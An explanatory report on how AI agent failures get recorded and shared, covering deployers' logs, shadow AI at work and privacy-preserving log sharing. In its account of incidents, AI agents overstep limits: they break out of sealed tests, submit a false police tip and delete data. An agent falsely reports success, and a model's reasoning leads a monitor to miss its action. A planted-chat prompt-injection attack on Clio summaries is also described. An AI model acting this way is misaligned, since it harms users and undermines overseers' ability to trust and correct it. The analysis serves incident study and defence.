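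The gap may have narrowed since then. Chen and colleagues attribute it partly to immature products, since 45.9% of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and partly to monitors that engineers had adapted from other kinds of service. Of the most severe incidents they examined, 49.8% involved degraded performance, 35.7% were failed deployments, and 14.5% were invalid outputs from the model, which users often had to report.

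Microsoft's database holds its records as a cloud host, most of them from before companies used agents widely. A host can see when a model stops answering, but its monitors can't detect when the model gives a bank a fluent but wrong answer about a customer. Somebody at the bank has to notice the error.

Surveys suggest that people do much of the work of spotting failed runs. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners, including 86 with deployed agents, and interviewed 20 deployment teams. According to *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), which quotes the results, 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the agents, and 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Some agents now work alone for much longer. But if people do most of the checking, their corrections are the best evidence of which runs went wrong, and these appear in the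 trace only if someone records them.

### How local are the failures?

*Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) supports the view that most failures are local. It examined 705 failures reported by users of open-source models and traced the main problems to the environment, settings and deployment software, not to flaws in the models. Wu's record also supports this view, because 18 of the 22 incidents were errors in software or operations without any fabrication by a model. Microsoft's does too, since about 85% of its severe incidents involved slow services or failed deployments.

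However, all three sources cover some failures more fully than others. People who run an open-source model on their own machines will complain if it crashes or won't load, but they are less likely to report a wrong answer they believed. The severe incidents in Microsoft's records are the ones that disrupted service for many customers, and a bad answer to one company seldom does that.

People can also easily confuse where a company fixed a failure with where it began. Chen and colleagues found that code bugs caused 21.5% of the incidents but only 7.6% of the fixes were code changes, because engineers under pressure prefer quick fixes, such as restoring the previous version. The retailer would probably add a line to the agent's instructions saying that people at one address may be different customers. Anyone who sorted failures by their fixes would then classify this one as a configuration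 failure.

Several things went wrong in the retailer's case, and they affect different people. The vague request is mostly the retailer's problem. If the agent's software has no check on mass deletions, every customer of the application maker is at risk. The model's error of treating a household as one person could affect anyone who uses that model on customer records. The retailer can't easily tell how widely each problem extends, because it sees only its own failures.

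### What developers see from their side

Developers see far more traffic than any deployer does. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through the company's public API. Claude rated the calls for risk and for how independently the agent was acting. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a rule that a person must approve actions. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, and only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering.

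No deployer could produce figures like these, but the figures show what agents attempt, not how it turns out. Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate API requests into one agent's session, so it had to judge each tool call individually, using the accompanying instructions and conversation. It can't tell whether a financial trade that Claude orders takes place, or whether an employee reviews an agent's work afterwards. For privacy reasons, its researchers couldn't read the underlying data themselves, and they left out groups of actions that too few customers performed. Leaving those groups out is sensible, but it could hide a rare failure.

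Suppose the retailer's agent ran on Claude and made its calls through the public API. Its run included two tool calls, the search and the deletion. If Anthropic had sampled the deletion, Claude would have had to guess whether it was reversible. It was reversible for 1,180 accounts but not for the other 20, depending on when the retailer had last run its backup. The false claim of success came after the last tool call, so a sample of tool calls would not have included it.

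Anthropic has a much better view of Claude Code, its own coding agent, because it can follow a session from start to finish. In a sample of 500,000 user interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. A later Anthropic study covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people. For coding, the sceptics are largely right that a developer can learn from its own traffic, since users correct many mistakes where it can see them. But it would still miss a bug that passes every test and breaks a customer's website a month later. Anthropic points out that software is relatively easy to test, while checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance can take a lot of effort.

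Developers can also use transcripts to run experiments that deployers can't. Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests that were supposed to be sealed off from the internet. Anthropic then reran the models from chosen points in the transcripts, changed the evidence they saw and examined their internal activity. It then built new tests based on the incidents. In one, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

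But Anthropic's earlier tests had not shown how severe the problem was. It had never tried a security exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signals about whether the setting was real. A developer can study a failure closely once it has an example, but until then it may not think of the right test. A retailer's trace in which members of one household were mistaken for duplicate records could be such an example.

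### What a search of old transcripts can find

Anthropic's 2026 reviews of its own transcripts are the best evidence of what companies can find in logs they already have. The reviews cover evaluations and internal use, so Anthropic was in effect both the model's developer and its deployer.

The July review scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, while gathering material for METR's planned independent investigation, Anthropic found a set of transcripts that the review had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

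Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes milder cases. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and bypassed tokens or fees that protected data. It had also used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal. Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* that the company had found the cases in a review of model activity that began in July.

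One of the forms belonged to the Philadelphia police. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a page about an unsolved murder. The page named a street but did not describe a suspect. Claude submitted a tip saying that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near that street. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts and buying things, but not submitting forms.

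Anthropic told the police about Claude's false tip on October 7, 81 days after it was submitted. The police had been unaware of the tip, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Only Anthropic's transcript showed that a model had invented the tip, and only the police records showed what had happened to it. After 81 days, an ordinary deployer might no longer have had the transcript, because LangSmith and Datadog keep traces for only about two weeks by default. Few deployers could afford to have a model read millions of old transcripts.

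Automated searches may also miss failures like the retailer's if they rely on the model's own reasoning. Anthropic checked whether its new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after a run, would have caught the main incidents. They would have missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the setting as simulated. A monitor that read the retailer's trace might similarly miss the failure because the model explained that the accounts were duplicates. The fact that several hundred customers couldn't log in would be harder to explain away.

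### What public lists can establish

METR's list *Documented AI Agent Incidents* had 44 entries in June 2026, all involving agents that took steps clearly against their users' intentions. METR's own evaluations produced 18 of the cases, and companies anonymously shared two more. Another 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. METR believes that most of these 24 publicly documented cases happened in real use.

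The numbers depend heavily on how much each company chose to publish, so they don't show that Anthropic's models misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. METR was also selective, listing only the cases it considered most interesting out of more than 100 cases of cheating it found in its own evaluations.

None of the agents on the list managed to disable a monitor or erase evidence from the logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every case. But an agent that did erase the evidence would be less likely to be on the list, and METR can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't catch or didn't report. The retailer's failure wouldn't qualify for the list, because the agent misread the data and there is no sign that it knowingly went against the employee's wishes.

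The AI Incident Database has broader coverage. Its page *AI agent system deployers* lists an incident in which an OpenAI agent reportedly deleted most of the files in a startup founder's home directory. Another entry concerns a Claude coding agent that reportedly reset a live production database. These public reports already show, without the retailer's logs, that agents sometimes delete the wrong things. But these were sudden losses that their victims could hardly miss. The coverage is also uneven, with 16 reports for each of the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July and three for the reset database.

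Public research worked well for the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Security researchers at Aim Labs found it by building the attack themselves, so no customer had to suffer a theft or share logs first. Deployers' logs aren't essential for finding flaws like this, which anyone with access to the product can look for.

However, a demonstration doesn't show whether criminals had already used the same trick. Finding that out would require records from Microsoft and its customers. Gaps like those in the EchoLeak advisories are normal in public sources. Ezell and colleagues point out that incident databases depend on voluntary reports and so rarely include sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning.

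### Why a count of incidents isn't a failure rate

None of these lists gives the number of tasks that agents carried out, the equivalent of the miles driven in McGregor's example of self-driving cars. Suppose one retailer reports 12 wrongful deletions in a year when its agent did 400,000 clean-ups, and a smaller competitor reports three when its agent did 10,000. The first retailer's rate is 3 per 100,000 clean-ups and its competitor's is 30, but on a list of incidents the first retailer looks four times worse.

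A failure rate can be calculated when the total number of cases is known. In hacking exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model had its cyber safeguards off, internet access on and instructions to break into something, so this rate doesn't show how often it would ruin a customer database.

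A failure rate also has to be calculated from the relevant total. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs, about one for every 23,500 of the 141,000 transcripts in the July search. The fourth incident raised the count to seven runs, about one for every 69 million of all 481 million transcripts in the wider search. The second rate is far more reassuring but much less meaningful, because the wider search included training runs and evaluations that had nothing to do with hacking.

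People also have to agree on what counts as one failure. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem, both for failures that recur and for a single model that causes harm across many separate deployments. For example, the retailer could honestly report one bad command, 1,200 deleted accounts or 20 permanent losses.

Deployers have the total, but a failure rate based only on complaints would be too low. The retailer could instead pick 500 clean-ups at random and have staff check whether the customers' accounts came out right. If five were wrong, the estimated failure rate would be 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3% to 2.3%. At 40,000 clean-ups a year, that would be about 130 to 930 bad ones. An outsider couldn't do this check without the retailer's cooperation, because it requires both the traces and knowledge of which customers are real.

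### The failures only deployers can document

Deployers' records matter most when a run ends normally but the result is wrong. The trace shows what the agent did, and a ticket or an employee's correction shows that the result was wrong. Usually only the deployer has both. Near misses are also usually identifiable only from the deployer's records, because the model developer gets no sign that staff had to undo the agent's work.

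Some failures also come from the way several systems fit together. In Wu's assistant, the failures that stayed hidden longest were where components meet, such as between the code and the machine it runs on, and no tests covered those places. The model developer and the database maker each see their own component's part of such a failure, but the deployer may be the only one able to connect the parts.

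Deployers can also compare models from different developers on the same work. Anthropic's figures on agents cover only its own models. A retailer that tried three companies' models on the same customer records could find out whether all three confuse households with people.

| Kind of failure | Who else could document it | What the deployer can add |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaw or jailbreak | Researchers, testers and the developer | Whether anyone used it against the company |
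| Agent breaks rules during a test | Testers and the developer | Whether it also happens in ordinary work |
| Coding mistake that the user corrects at once | The developer, if it runs the coding tool | Whether the corrected code failed later |
| Sudden loss, such as a deleted database | Public databases, if someone speaks up | The trace and the number of similar runs that went well |
| Wrong result reported as a success | Usually nobody | What the right result was, how long the error stayed hidden and who noticed |
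| Near miss that staff caught | Usually nobody | What the agent was about to do, or what staff had to undo |
| Failure rate for a business task | Nobody without the deployer's help | The number of runs and a checked sample |

Even the deployer will miss some failures. Sidhu and colleagues note that when harm is spread thinly, detecting it can depend entirely on reports from the people affected. In the recruitment version of the retailer's case, a wife whose application the agent discarded would probably assume that she hadn't been chosen, and so would have no reason to complain. Without a complaint, the retailer wouldn't think to open the trace.

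## Shadow AI: workplace use missing from the employer's logs

The retailer had a trace to open because it had bought the agent and could monitor it. Employees also use shadow AI, which is AI that their employer has not approved and often cannot see. Suppose an employee who finds the retailer's agent slow copies 300 customer records into a chatbot on a personal account, asks which ones are duplicates, and deletes those by hand. If the chatbot mistakes members of a household for one person, the database log will show that an employee deleted some accounts, but nothing in the retailer's systems will show that an AI model chose them.

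Shadow AI is common, though estimates vary widely and often measure different things. Its failures may also go unreported, since an employee who broke the rules to use a tool has good reason not to mention that it went wrong.

### Where the record ends up

With an approved agent, the employer, as deployer, holds the fullest record and the model developer sees part of it. If an employee uses a personal chatbot account instead, the developer stores the conversation, often until the employee deletes it, and the employer has no record of it. The developer may not know that the conversation is company work, because its customer is the employee, who signed up with a private email address. Any retention terms the employer has negotiated don't apply.

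The retailer is still responsible for its customers' data under the GDPR, but it can't find or delete this copy. An employee who resigns keeps the conversation. The developer might learn more from it than from the retailer's own agent, because an employee who discovers the mistake may go back to the chatbot and complain, which would put the complaint in the same record as the error.

Some employees sign up with their work email address but use a free or personal plan. These accounts look official, but the employer can't administer them. Consumer chatbots commonly let users opt out of training, so Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) is too sweeping when it says the data in these accounts goes into training public models.

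Shadow AI also includes unapproved AI features in approved software, such as automatic summaries of video calls. When an employee turns one on, the software firm holds the record. The employer already has a contract with that firm, so it may be able to get the summaries if it knows they exist.

Browser extensions are small programs that run inside the browser, for example to draft emails. Their makers may receive text from the pages an employee opens, including customer records in the employer's software, and may pass it to a model developer. According to Akamai, about 42% of AI extensions ask for permission to run scripts, compared with 15% of all extensions.

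A programmer can also run a coding agent on a work laptop with a personal API key, which the AI developer uses to identify the account to bill. The developer receives the model calls under the programmer's name, and the agent may save its sessions on the laptop. The employer sees only the finished code. Akamai describes how a malicious extension could steal the keys that Cursor, a coding tool, stored in a database on the user's machine.

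An employee can also download an open model and run it on a laptop. The prompts never leave the machine, so this may be the safest form of shadow AI for customers' privacy. It is also the hardest to study, because the only record may be a chat history that the employee can delete.

### How common it is

The largest survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025), covered more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries. Of the employees who use AI at work, 70% said they use free public tools, 42% use tools their employer provides and 18% use public tools they pay for (respondents could choose more than one answer). About 48% had uploaded company information, such as sales or customer data, to a public tool.

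Much of this use broke no rule. Only 34% of employees said their organisation had a policy guiding the use of generative AI, and another 6% said their organisation banned it. About 41% said there was neither a policy nor a ban, and 19% didn't know. The comparisons with earlier years use answers from 2024, so the figures may already be out of date. KPMG also sells advice on managing AI.

IBM, which sells security software, sponsors an annual study of data breaches. The *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) was the first edition to measure shadow AI. For the next edition, the Ponemon Institute studied 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, according to IBM (2026). The law firm Baker Donelson reports in *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) that the share of incidents involving shadow AI rose from 20% to 43%. The study included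 only organisations that had a breach, so the 43% doesn't show how many companies have shadow AI or how likely it is to cause a breach.

In a June 2026 survey, PagerDuty (2026), which sells software for handling technical incidents, asked more directly about breaking rules. Of the respondents who had used AI for work, 66% said they had used tools they believed company policy did not allow. The share was 72% at companies with at least 1,500 employees and 60% at smaller ones. According to PagerDuty, Wakefield Research surveyed 1,250 office professionals in non-technical jobs at companies with revenue of at least $500 million, so the result may not hold for small firms or for programmers.

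An older survey by 1Password, which sells password and access software, produced a much lower figure. In 2025, the company found that 27% of 5,200 knowledge workers had used unapproved AI tools, according to Particle.news' *Shadow AI Becomes Second-Largest Shadow IT Risk at Work, New Report Finds* (2025).

Security firms can also measure use directly. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* uses data that almost a hundred organisations contributed, covering October 2024 to November 2025. It found that 67% of people who used AI services on company devices did so through non-corporate accounts. The share of employees who regularly used AI on those devices rose from 15% to 45%. In Verizon's previous report, as DomainTools summarises it, 72% of regular users had non-corporate accounts, and another 17% used a work address without the company's integrated login.

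The share of AI users on outside accounts fell slightly, but the number of these users grew a lot. If the 67% figure holds for regular users, about 30% of all employees in the data regularly used AI through an outside account, up from roughly 10% a year earlier.

Akamai counted conversations instead of people, using data from LayerX, a browser security firm it had acquired. About 47% of AI conversations took place under personal identities. Of the other 53%, about one in seven were on personal plans under a work email address. In total, about 55% of the conversations took place outside the companies' business licences. Akamai doesn't say how many companies or employees the data covers.

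### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement comes from counting different things. If seven people at a company use personal accounts for 10 conversations a month each, and three use company accounts for 50 each, personal accounts have 70% of the users but only 32% of the conversations. Real use is also uneven. The average user in LayerX's data had 36 conversations, but the busiest 5% had at least 144 each.

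Personal accounts also aren't necessarily forbidden. An employee who uses one at a company with no AI policy would count towards Verizon's 67% but would probably answer no to PagerDuty's question. A programmer who runs an unapproved agent through a company account wouldn't count towards Verizon's figure but would probably answer yes to PagerDuty. PagerDuty's 66% also includes people who have used a tool they thought was off limits only once.

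People easily lose these distinctions when they repeat the figures. The 45% in Verizon's report covers regular users of AI, "authorized or not", but the top of its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), gives it as the share of employees using unapproved shadow AI. PagerDuty applied its 66% to office professionals in general, although its report had limited the figure to those who had used AI for work. The headline of Udinmwen's *'Intentionally hide using AI'* (2026) went further, describing two-thirds of office workers as secretly using banned tools. But 53% of the rule-breakers in the survey had received informal feedback about their AI use, which means many of them had not kept it secret.

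Surveys also rely on people being honest and knowing the rules. The University of Melbourne and KPMG kept their survey anonymous but warn that people may still have understated their misuse. In the same survey, 56% of AI users had used a tool at work without knowing whether they were allowed to. Device measurements avoid these problems, but they miss personal phones and home computers. The companies in these data sets also had security tools that could detect the use, and other companies may have as much shadow AI without being able to see it.

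Most of the survey sponsors sell a remedy, which is a reason to check their methods. Teramind, which sells employee-monitoring software, reported in June 2026 that 48% of employees would keep using AI even under a ban and that 62% of Gen Z employees hide their use. But its survey covered 300 enterprise security leaders, according to Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (2026). Unless there was a second sample, those percentages can't come from employees describing their own behavior.

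In IBM's 2025 study, an incident involving shadow AI cost $4.63 million on average, about $190,000 more than the average breach. But the same study put the extra cost associated with high levels of shadow AI at $670,000, as Human Resources Director reports. Neither figure shows that shadow AI caused the extra cost, since companies with a lot of it may be larger or worse run.

It seems safe to say that at least a quarter of office workers have used unapproved AI tools, and in many companies around half of AI conversations are missing from the employer's own AI logs. More exact figures would require survey answers and device data from the same employees.

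### How employers look for it

Employers have several ways to find shadow AI, but each misses some forms of it. One is a network proxy, a server that employees' web traffic passes through on its way to the internet.

| Method | What it can find | What it misses | What it reveals about employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network proxy | Visits to AI websites from the company network | Phones on mobile data, local models and, often, which account someone used | Sites visited, plus the content if the employer decrypts it |
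| Browser monitoring | Accounts, prompts, uploads, pasted text and extensions | Coding agents and other programs outside the browser | Potentially everything they type into a chatbot |
| Device monitoring | Coding agents and local models | Personal devices, and AI features that run on a software firm's servers | Programs, files and, with some products, screenshots |
| Spending records | Subscriptions and API charges on company cards or expense claims | Free tools, and tools employees pay for themselves | Work purchases |

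Spending records are the least intrusive method, but they can't detect free tools, which 70% of employees who use AI told the University of Melbourne and KPMG they use. Browser monitoring is the most informative. Akamai, which now sells it, recommends that companies inspect prompts, responses, uploads and copied text in real time. This would recreate much of the missing record, and the retailer would have known about the 300 customer records if it had done this. But monitoring would also capture an employee asking a chatbot about a pregnancy or a complaint against their manager, and the monitoring firm might keep its own copy of the conversation.

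A company could record that someone used a personal account without recording what they typed. That would be enough to count shadow AI use but not to explain a failure, as with a trace that lacks content.

The law on such monitoring varies a lot. Under the GDPR, an employer needs a legal basis for monitoring, must tell employees about it and may collect only the data its purpose requires. Employees' consent is rarely a valid basis, because they can't easily refuse. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a company had read an employee's private messages on a work account and dismissed him. The company had banned personal use, but the European Court of Human Rights still found a violation of his right to privacy, because the Romanian courts hadn't properly checked whether he had been warned that the company might read his messages, or whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

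Some European countries also give staff representatives a say in workplace monitoring. In Germany, a works council generally has to agree before an employer introduces software that can monitor employees' behaviour. French employers that have a staff committee must consult it first.

US employers have more freedom to monitor their own systems and devices. New York, Connecticut and Delaware require them to give notice of electronic monitoring, and California's privacy law requires larger companies to tell employees what personal information they collect. If the retailer had staff in California and France, it could probably read prompts on work laptops in California after giving notice, but in France it would have to justify reading them when it could block the website instead.

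Monitoring may also make employees more secretive, since someone who knows the company reads prompts on the laptop can use a phone instead. In organisations that use AI, 42% of employees said AI had increased monitoring and surveillance. The University of Melbourne and KPMG warn that this can reduce trust if employees think it means managers distrust them.

### Why employees hide it, and what might change that

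Most reasons for using unapproved tools are ordinary. In a 2026 survey by Ricoh, an office technology company, 45% of workers said they used such tools at least monthly to get work done quickly, and 53% said approved tools created extra work and friction. Canadian HR Reporter's *Why do employees keep turning to shadow AI?* (2026) also quotes Emmanuelle Vaast, a dean of management at McGill University, who says that companies usually leave approval to IT departments, which concentrate on security and can't always anticipate what employees need.

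About 57% of the AI-using employees in the Melbourne survey had used AI without being open about it, for example by avoiding revealing that they had used it or by presenting its output as their own. Some may hide it because they worry about looking lazy or replaceable. Others may be unsure of the rules and think it safer not to ask.

Fear of punishment is also reasonable. Of the people who told PagerDuty they had broken the rules, 48% had faced formal consequences, such as a warning. Disapproval from coworkers was less common, at 28% globally, but reached 47% in Japan. Taken literally, PagerDuty's figures mean that about a third of everyone who had used AI for work had been formally disciplined for it. This seems high, so some respondents may have counted mild reprimands.

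Inappropriate uses of generative AI, such as uploading company data, were most common among employees who said their organisation banned it (67%), followed by those with a policy guiding its use (56%) and those with no policy (33%). The University of Melbourne and KPMG conclude that outright bans may be ineffective. The comparison is strong evidence that a ban doesn't end inappropriate use, but it can't show that bans make it worse. A company may impose a ban because employees have already been careless, and people can't easily break a policy that doesn't exist.

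The case for providing approved tools is plausible but relies on indirect evidence. Verizon's figure for outside accounts fell from 72% to 67%, which would fit with companies buying more licences. But in the 1Password survey, 73% of workers said their employer encouraged experimenting with AI, and 27% had used unapproved tools. The Ricoh results suggest that an approved tool won't replace a personal account unless it is about as quick to use.

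A company could also offer an amnesty, during which employees could declare the tools they use without punishment. None of these surveys tested one. An amnesty would probably reveal which tools employees like, but once it ended they would have less reason to keep the company informed, unless it approved those tools or equally good alternatives.

### Failures that employees have reason to hide

Suppose the employee with the personal chatbot realises that the chatbot has mistaken couples for duplicates. To report this accurately, they would have to admit to using a forbidden tool and to giving a chatbot company the names and addresses of 300 customers. The retailer would then have to consider whether it had a breach to report under the GDPR. Saying "I deleted the wrong accounts" would be much easier. The support ticket would then record a human error, and the retailer might respond by retraining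 the employee.

Such mistakes are probably common. In the Melbourne survey, 56% of employees who use AI said they had made mistakes in their work because of it. The survey doesn't show how many of those mistakes involved unapproved tools or how many people told their manager, but an employee who hides their use of a tool can't easily disclose its errors.

Comparing logs with employees' reports won't correct for this. Statisticians can sometimes use two incomplete lists to estimate the total number of cases, including those missing from both, by multiplying the lengths of the lists and dividing by the number of cases that appear on both. This works if the lists are independent and every case has the same chance of appearing on a given list.

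Suppose a company has 100 AI failures in a year, 60 with approved tools and 40 with personal accounts. Its log review finds 30 of the 60, employees report 20 of the 60, and 10 failures appear on both lists. The formula gives 30 × 20 ÷ 10 = 60, which is the correct total for approved tools. But the estimate leaves out the 40 failures in personal accounts, because the company has no logs of them and no employee reported them.

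The retailer's own failure rate would have the same gap. A random sample of 500 of its agent's clean-ups wouldn't include any that employees had done with a personal chatbot. Those might fail more often, because the chatbot lacks the instructions and checks that the retailer built into its agent, or less often, because the employee looks at each account before deleting it.

The employee can still supply the missing record by exporting the conversation. They are more likely to do so if the company promises not to discipline people for using an unapproved tool if they promptly report its failure. The promise couldn't cover everything, because the retailer would still have to deal with the customers' data. But the support ticket could then record that a chatbot had picked the accounts, and the conversation would show how it had mixed them up.

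## Can logs be shared without exposing customers, employees and trade secrets?

An exported conversation that explains an employee's mistake can also contain the names and addresses of 300 customers. Much of the best evidence about AI failures has this problem. A company can usually share what went wrong without sharing the log, by writing a short account or reproducing the failure with invented customer data. Sharing real logs is harder because software that removes private details misses some and can also remove the detail that explains the failure. Methods that combine many logs protect people better but tend to leave out rare failures.

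### What a trace can expose

The retailer's trace of its failed clean-up contains a long list of customers with their addresses, which in effect shows who lives with whom. If a tool call included the database password, anyone who reads the trace could open the database. The trace also contains the application maker's standing instructions, which the maker may regard as a trade secret. A coding agent's trace would contain source code.

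Prompts can also reveal business plans. The employee might have explained that the accounts needed merging before the retailer sold its French business. The trace records the employee's conduct too, including when they sent a vague request and that they didn't check the result. Deleting the employee's name may not help much, since colleagues know who does the clean-ups.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a paper by Anthropic researchers, estimated that about 10% of a sample of 5,000 consumer conversations with Claude contained information that could identify a person, a small group or a specific organisation. The share is probably higher for business agents, which often read whole customer records.

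### Full logs under contract

A company shares the most information by handing over the whole log under a contract that limits who may read it, for what purpose and for how long. The retailer can also attach the support tickets and the backup log. But this protects the data only if the recipient honors the contract and keeps its systems secure.

A contract also doesn't take the data outside privacy law. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, published its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* in July 2026. The draft gives an example close to the retailer's, in which an online shop sends excerpts from its customer records to an agency for analysis. Because the agency works on the shop's behalf and the shop can identify the customers, the excerpts are personal data for both.

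An independent research institute may be in a different position if it can't realistically link the records it receives to anyone. A contractual promise not to identify people isn't enough to meet this condition. The EDPB accepts such promises only as a supplement to technical measures, because the parties can revise or ignore them.

### Redacted traces

Redaction removes or replaces private details before anyone else sees the trace. Simple tools search for patterns, such as the format of a card number or an access key. Others use a model trained to recognise names and places, or use a language model to rewrite the text without private information. A company can redact when it records the trace or later, on a copy. Redacting a copy is better for investigating failures, because the company keeps the original.

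In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) wrote 100 realistic medical chats and had small models summarise them, with instructions to leave out personally identifiable information. Claude Haiku 3's summaries still revealed the person's gender in 53% of cases, the disease in 49%, some symptoms in 27% and the age in 22%. Someone who already knows a friend's age and symptoms could recognise the friend from such details without a name. The models arguably did roughly as they were told, because the instructions mentioned details such as names and addresses but not diseases.

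They also tested 100 coding chats that each contained a random access key, and recovered the key from 56 of them. In these chats the user asked the model to reproduce the key exactly, which most users wouldn't do. A filter for long random strings might have caught more of the keys, but business plans have no such pattern to search for.

Redaction can also hide the failure. Suppose a tool replaces every name in the retailer's trace with "NAME" and every address with "ADDRESS". The accounts of a husband and wife now look identical, so merging them seems correct. A better tool gives each value its own label and uses that label throughout. The two accounts then read "FIRST-1 SURNAME-1, ADDRESS-1" and "FIRST-2 SURNAME-1, ADDRESS-1", and an engineer can see that the agent confused two people in one home.

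That version reveals more, and the retailer would have to check whether it is anonymous. The EDPB proposes three tests:

- **No record isolation:** no combination of details in the data is unique to one person. A household of seven with an unusual series of order dates would fail.
- **No linkage:** nobody can match a record to information about the same person elsewhere, such as a neighbour's knowledge of when a sofa arrived.
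- **No inference:** the data doesn't allow anyone to work out something specific and meaningful about an individual.

Data that passes all three tests is anonymous, while data that fails one needs further analysis and may still count as anonymous if the chance of identifying somebody is insignificant in practice. If even one of the 1,200 customers remains identifiable, the EDPB treats the whole file as personal data unless the company handles the parts separately. The retailer could reduce the risk by sharing two households instead of hundreds and dropping the order dates.

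A company could avoid exposing customers by rerunning the task on a test database of ten invented households. If the model makes the same mistake, the new trace shows the failure and contains no real customer data. Software engineers often report bugs this way. But the model may behave differently the second time, and the trace would still include the application maker's instructions.

### Structured incident forms

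A form reveals less than a trace because a person chooses what goes into it. The retailer could fill in its form with the short entry it might send to an exchange, including how customers found the error, and add that the agent had no check on mass deletions. Ranges make the reporting company harder to identify, such as "1,000 to 10,000 records" instead of 1,200, or a quarter of the year instead of a date. Someone should check free-text boxes before the form is shared, because people type names into them.

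Readers can't check whether a form is accurate. If the retailer had blamed the failure on a careless employee, nobody could find the model's error by reading the form. A short redacted excerpt from the trace would make the form much more convincing.

### How Clio summarises conversations in groups

Anthropic built Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights, to study how people use Claude without reading their conversations. Tamkin and colleagues describe the steps:

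1. **Extraction.** A small model reads each conversation and answers set questions, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details. Ordinary code answers simple questions, such as how many messages there were.
2. **Grouping.** Software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then puts summaries with similar numbers together.
3. **Minimum size.** Clio discards groups with too few conversations or too few accounts.
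4. **Description.** A larger model reads a sample of summaries from each group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. **Privacy check.** Another model scores each description from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes the groups that fail.

Clio then arranges the groups into broader categories for people to browse. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

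To measure Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy was 84% on a second set about harmful subjects. In the privacy test, the share of texts with private information fell from about 10% in the raw conversations to 1.5% after extraction, and no final description scored below 4.

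These figures are good, but they only measure how well Clio recognises topics. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns against citing them for questions about the model's behaviour, which the original tests didn't cover. It adds that the descriptions tend to overstate problems. If a question asks what Claude did wrong and offers no way to answer "nothing", Claude will find a fault in every conversation. Clio also has access only to the conversation, not to the retailer's support tickets.

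Anthropic left business customers out of its 2024 results. Its September 2025 Economic Index analyzed a large part of its direct API traffic, which comes mostly from businesses. In the next edition, which covers November 2025, fixing software errors accounted for about one in ten API records (Anthropic, 2026). Aggregate methods now cover business use, but they mainly describe tasks. Anthropic also had Claude estimate how often it succeeds, but that estimate would probably count the retailer's run as a success.

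### An attack on grouped summaries

Annamalai and colleagues also tested whether an outsider could make Clio reveal someone's secrets. They attacked their own copy of the system, using 1,000 real chats from a public collection and one invented medical chat. The attacker knew the age, gender and one symptom of the person in the invented chat, and tried to learn the disease.

The attacker first submits 49 almost identical chats that mention the known details about the target. If the software puts them in a group with the target's chat, that group reaches the minimum size of 50. The planted chats also contain hidden instructions for the summarising model to include the disease in its description. The attacker can then look for the disease in the published summaries.

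When Clio ran on Claude models, the attack found the right disease for 39% of targets, compared with 22% for a model guessing from the known details. A more cautious version of the attack answered for only 17% of targets but was right every time. That version still exposed 2% of targets when the system held 100,000 chats and the attacker knew five symptoms. Annamalai and colleagues tested the privacy check separately, and it flagged none of the 163 descriptions from which the attack had extracted a disease.

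Anthropic considers the attack possible but impractical. It publishes the dates of a study's sample only afterwards, so an attacker wouldn't know when to plant chats, and few planted chats would be selected in a random sample from a huge volume of traffic. It also hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users from published summaries. According to Anthropic, they couldn't identify anyone, although they linked one group to a popular open-source project. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit didn't consider planted chats.

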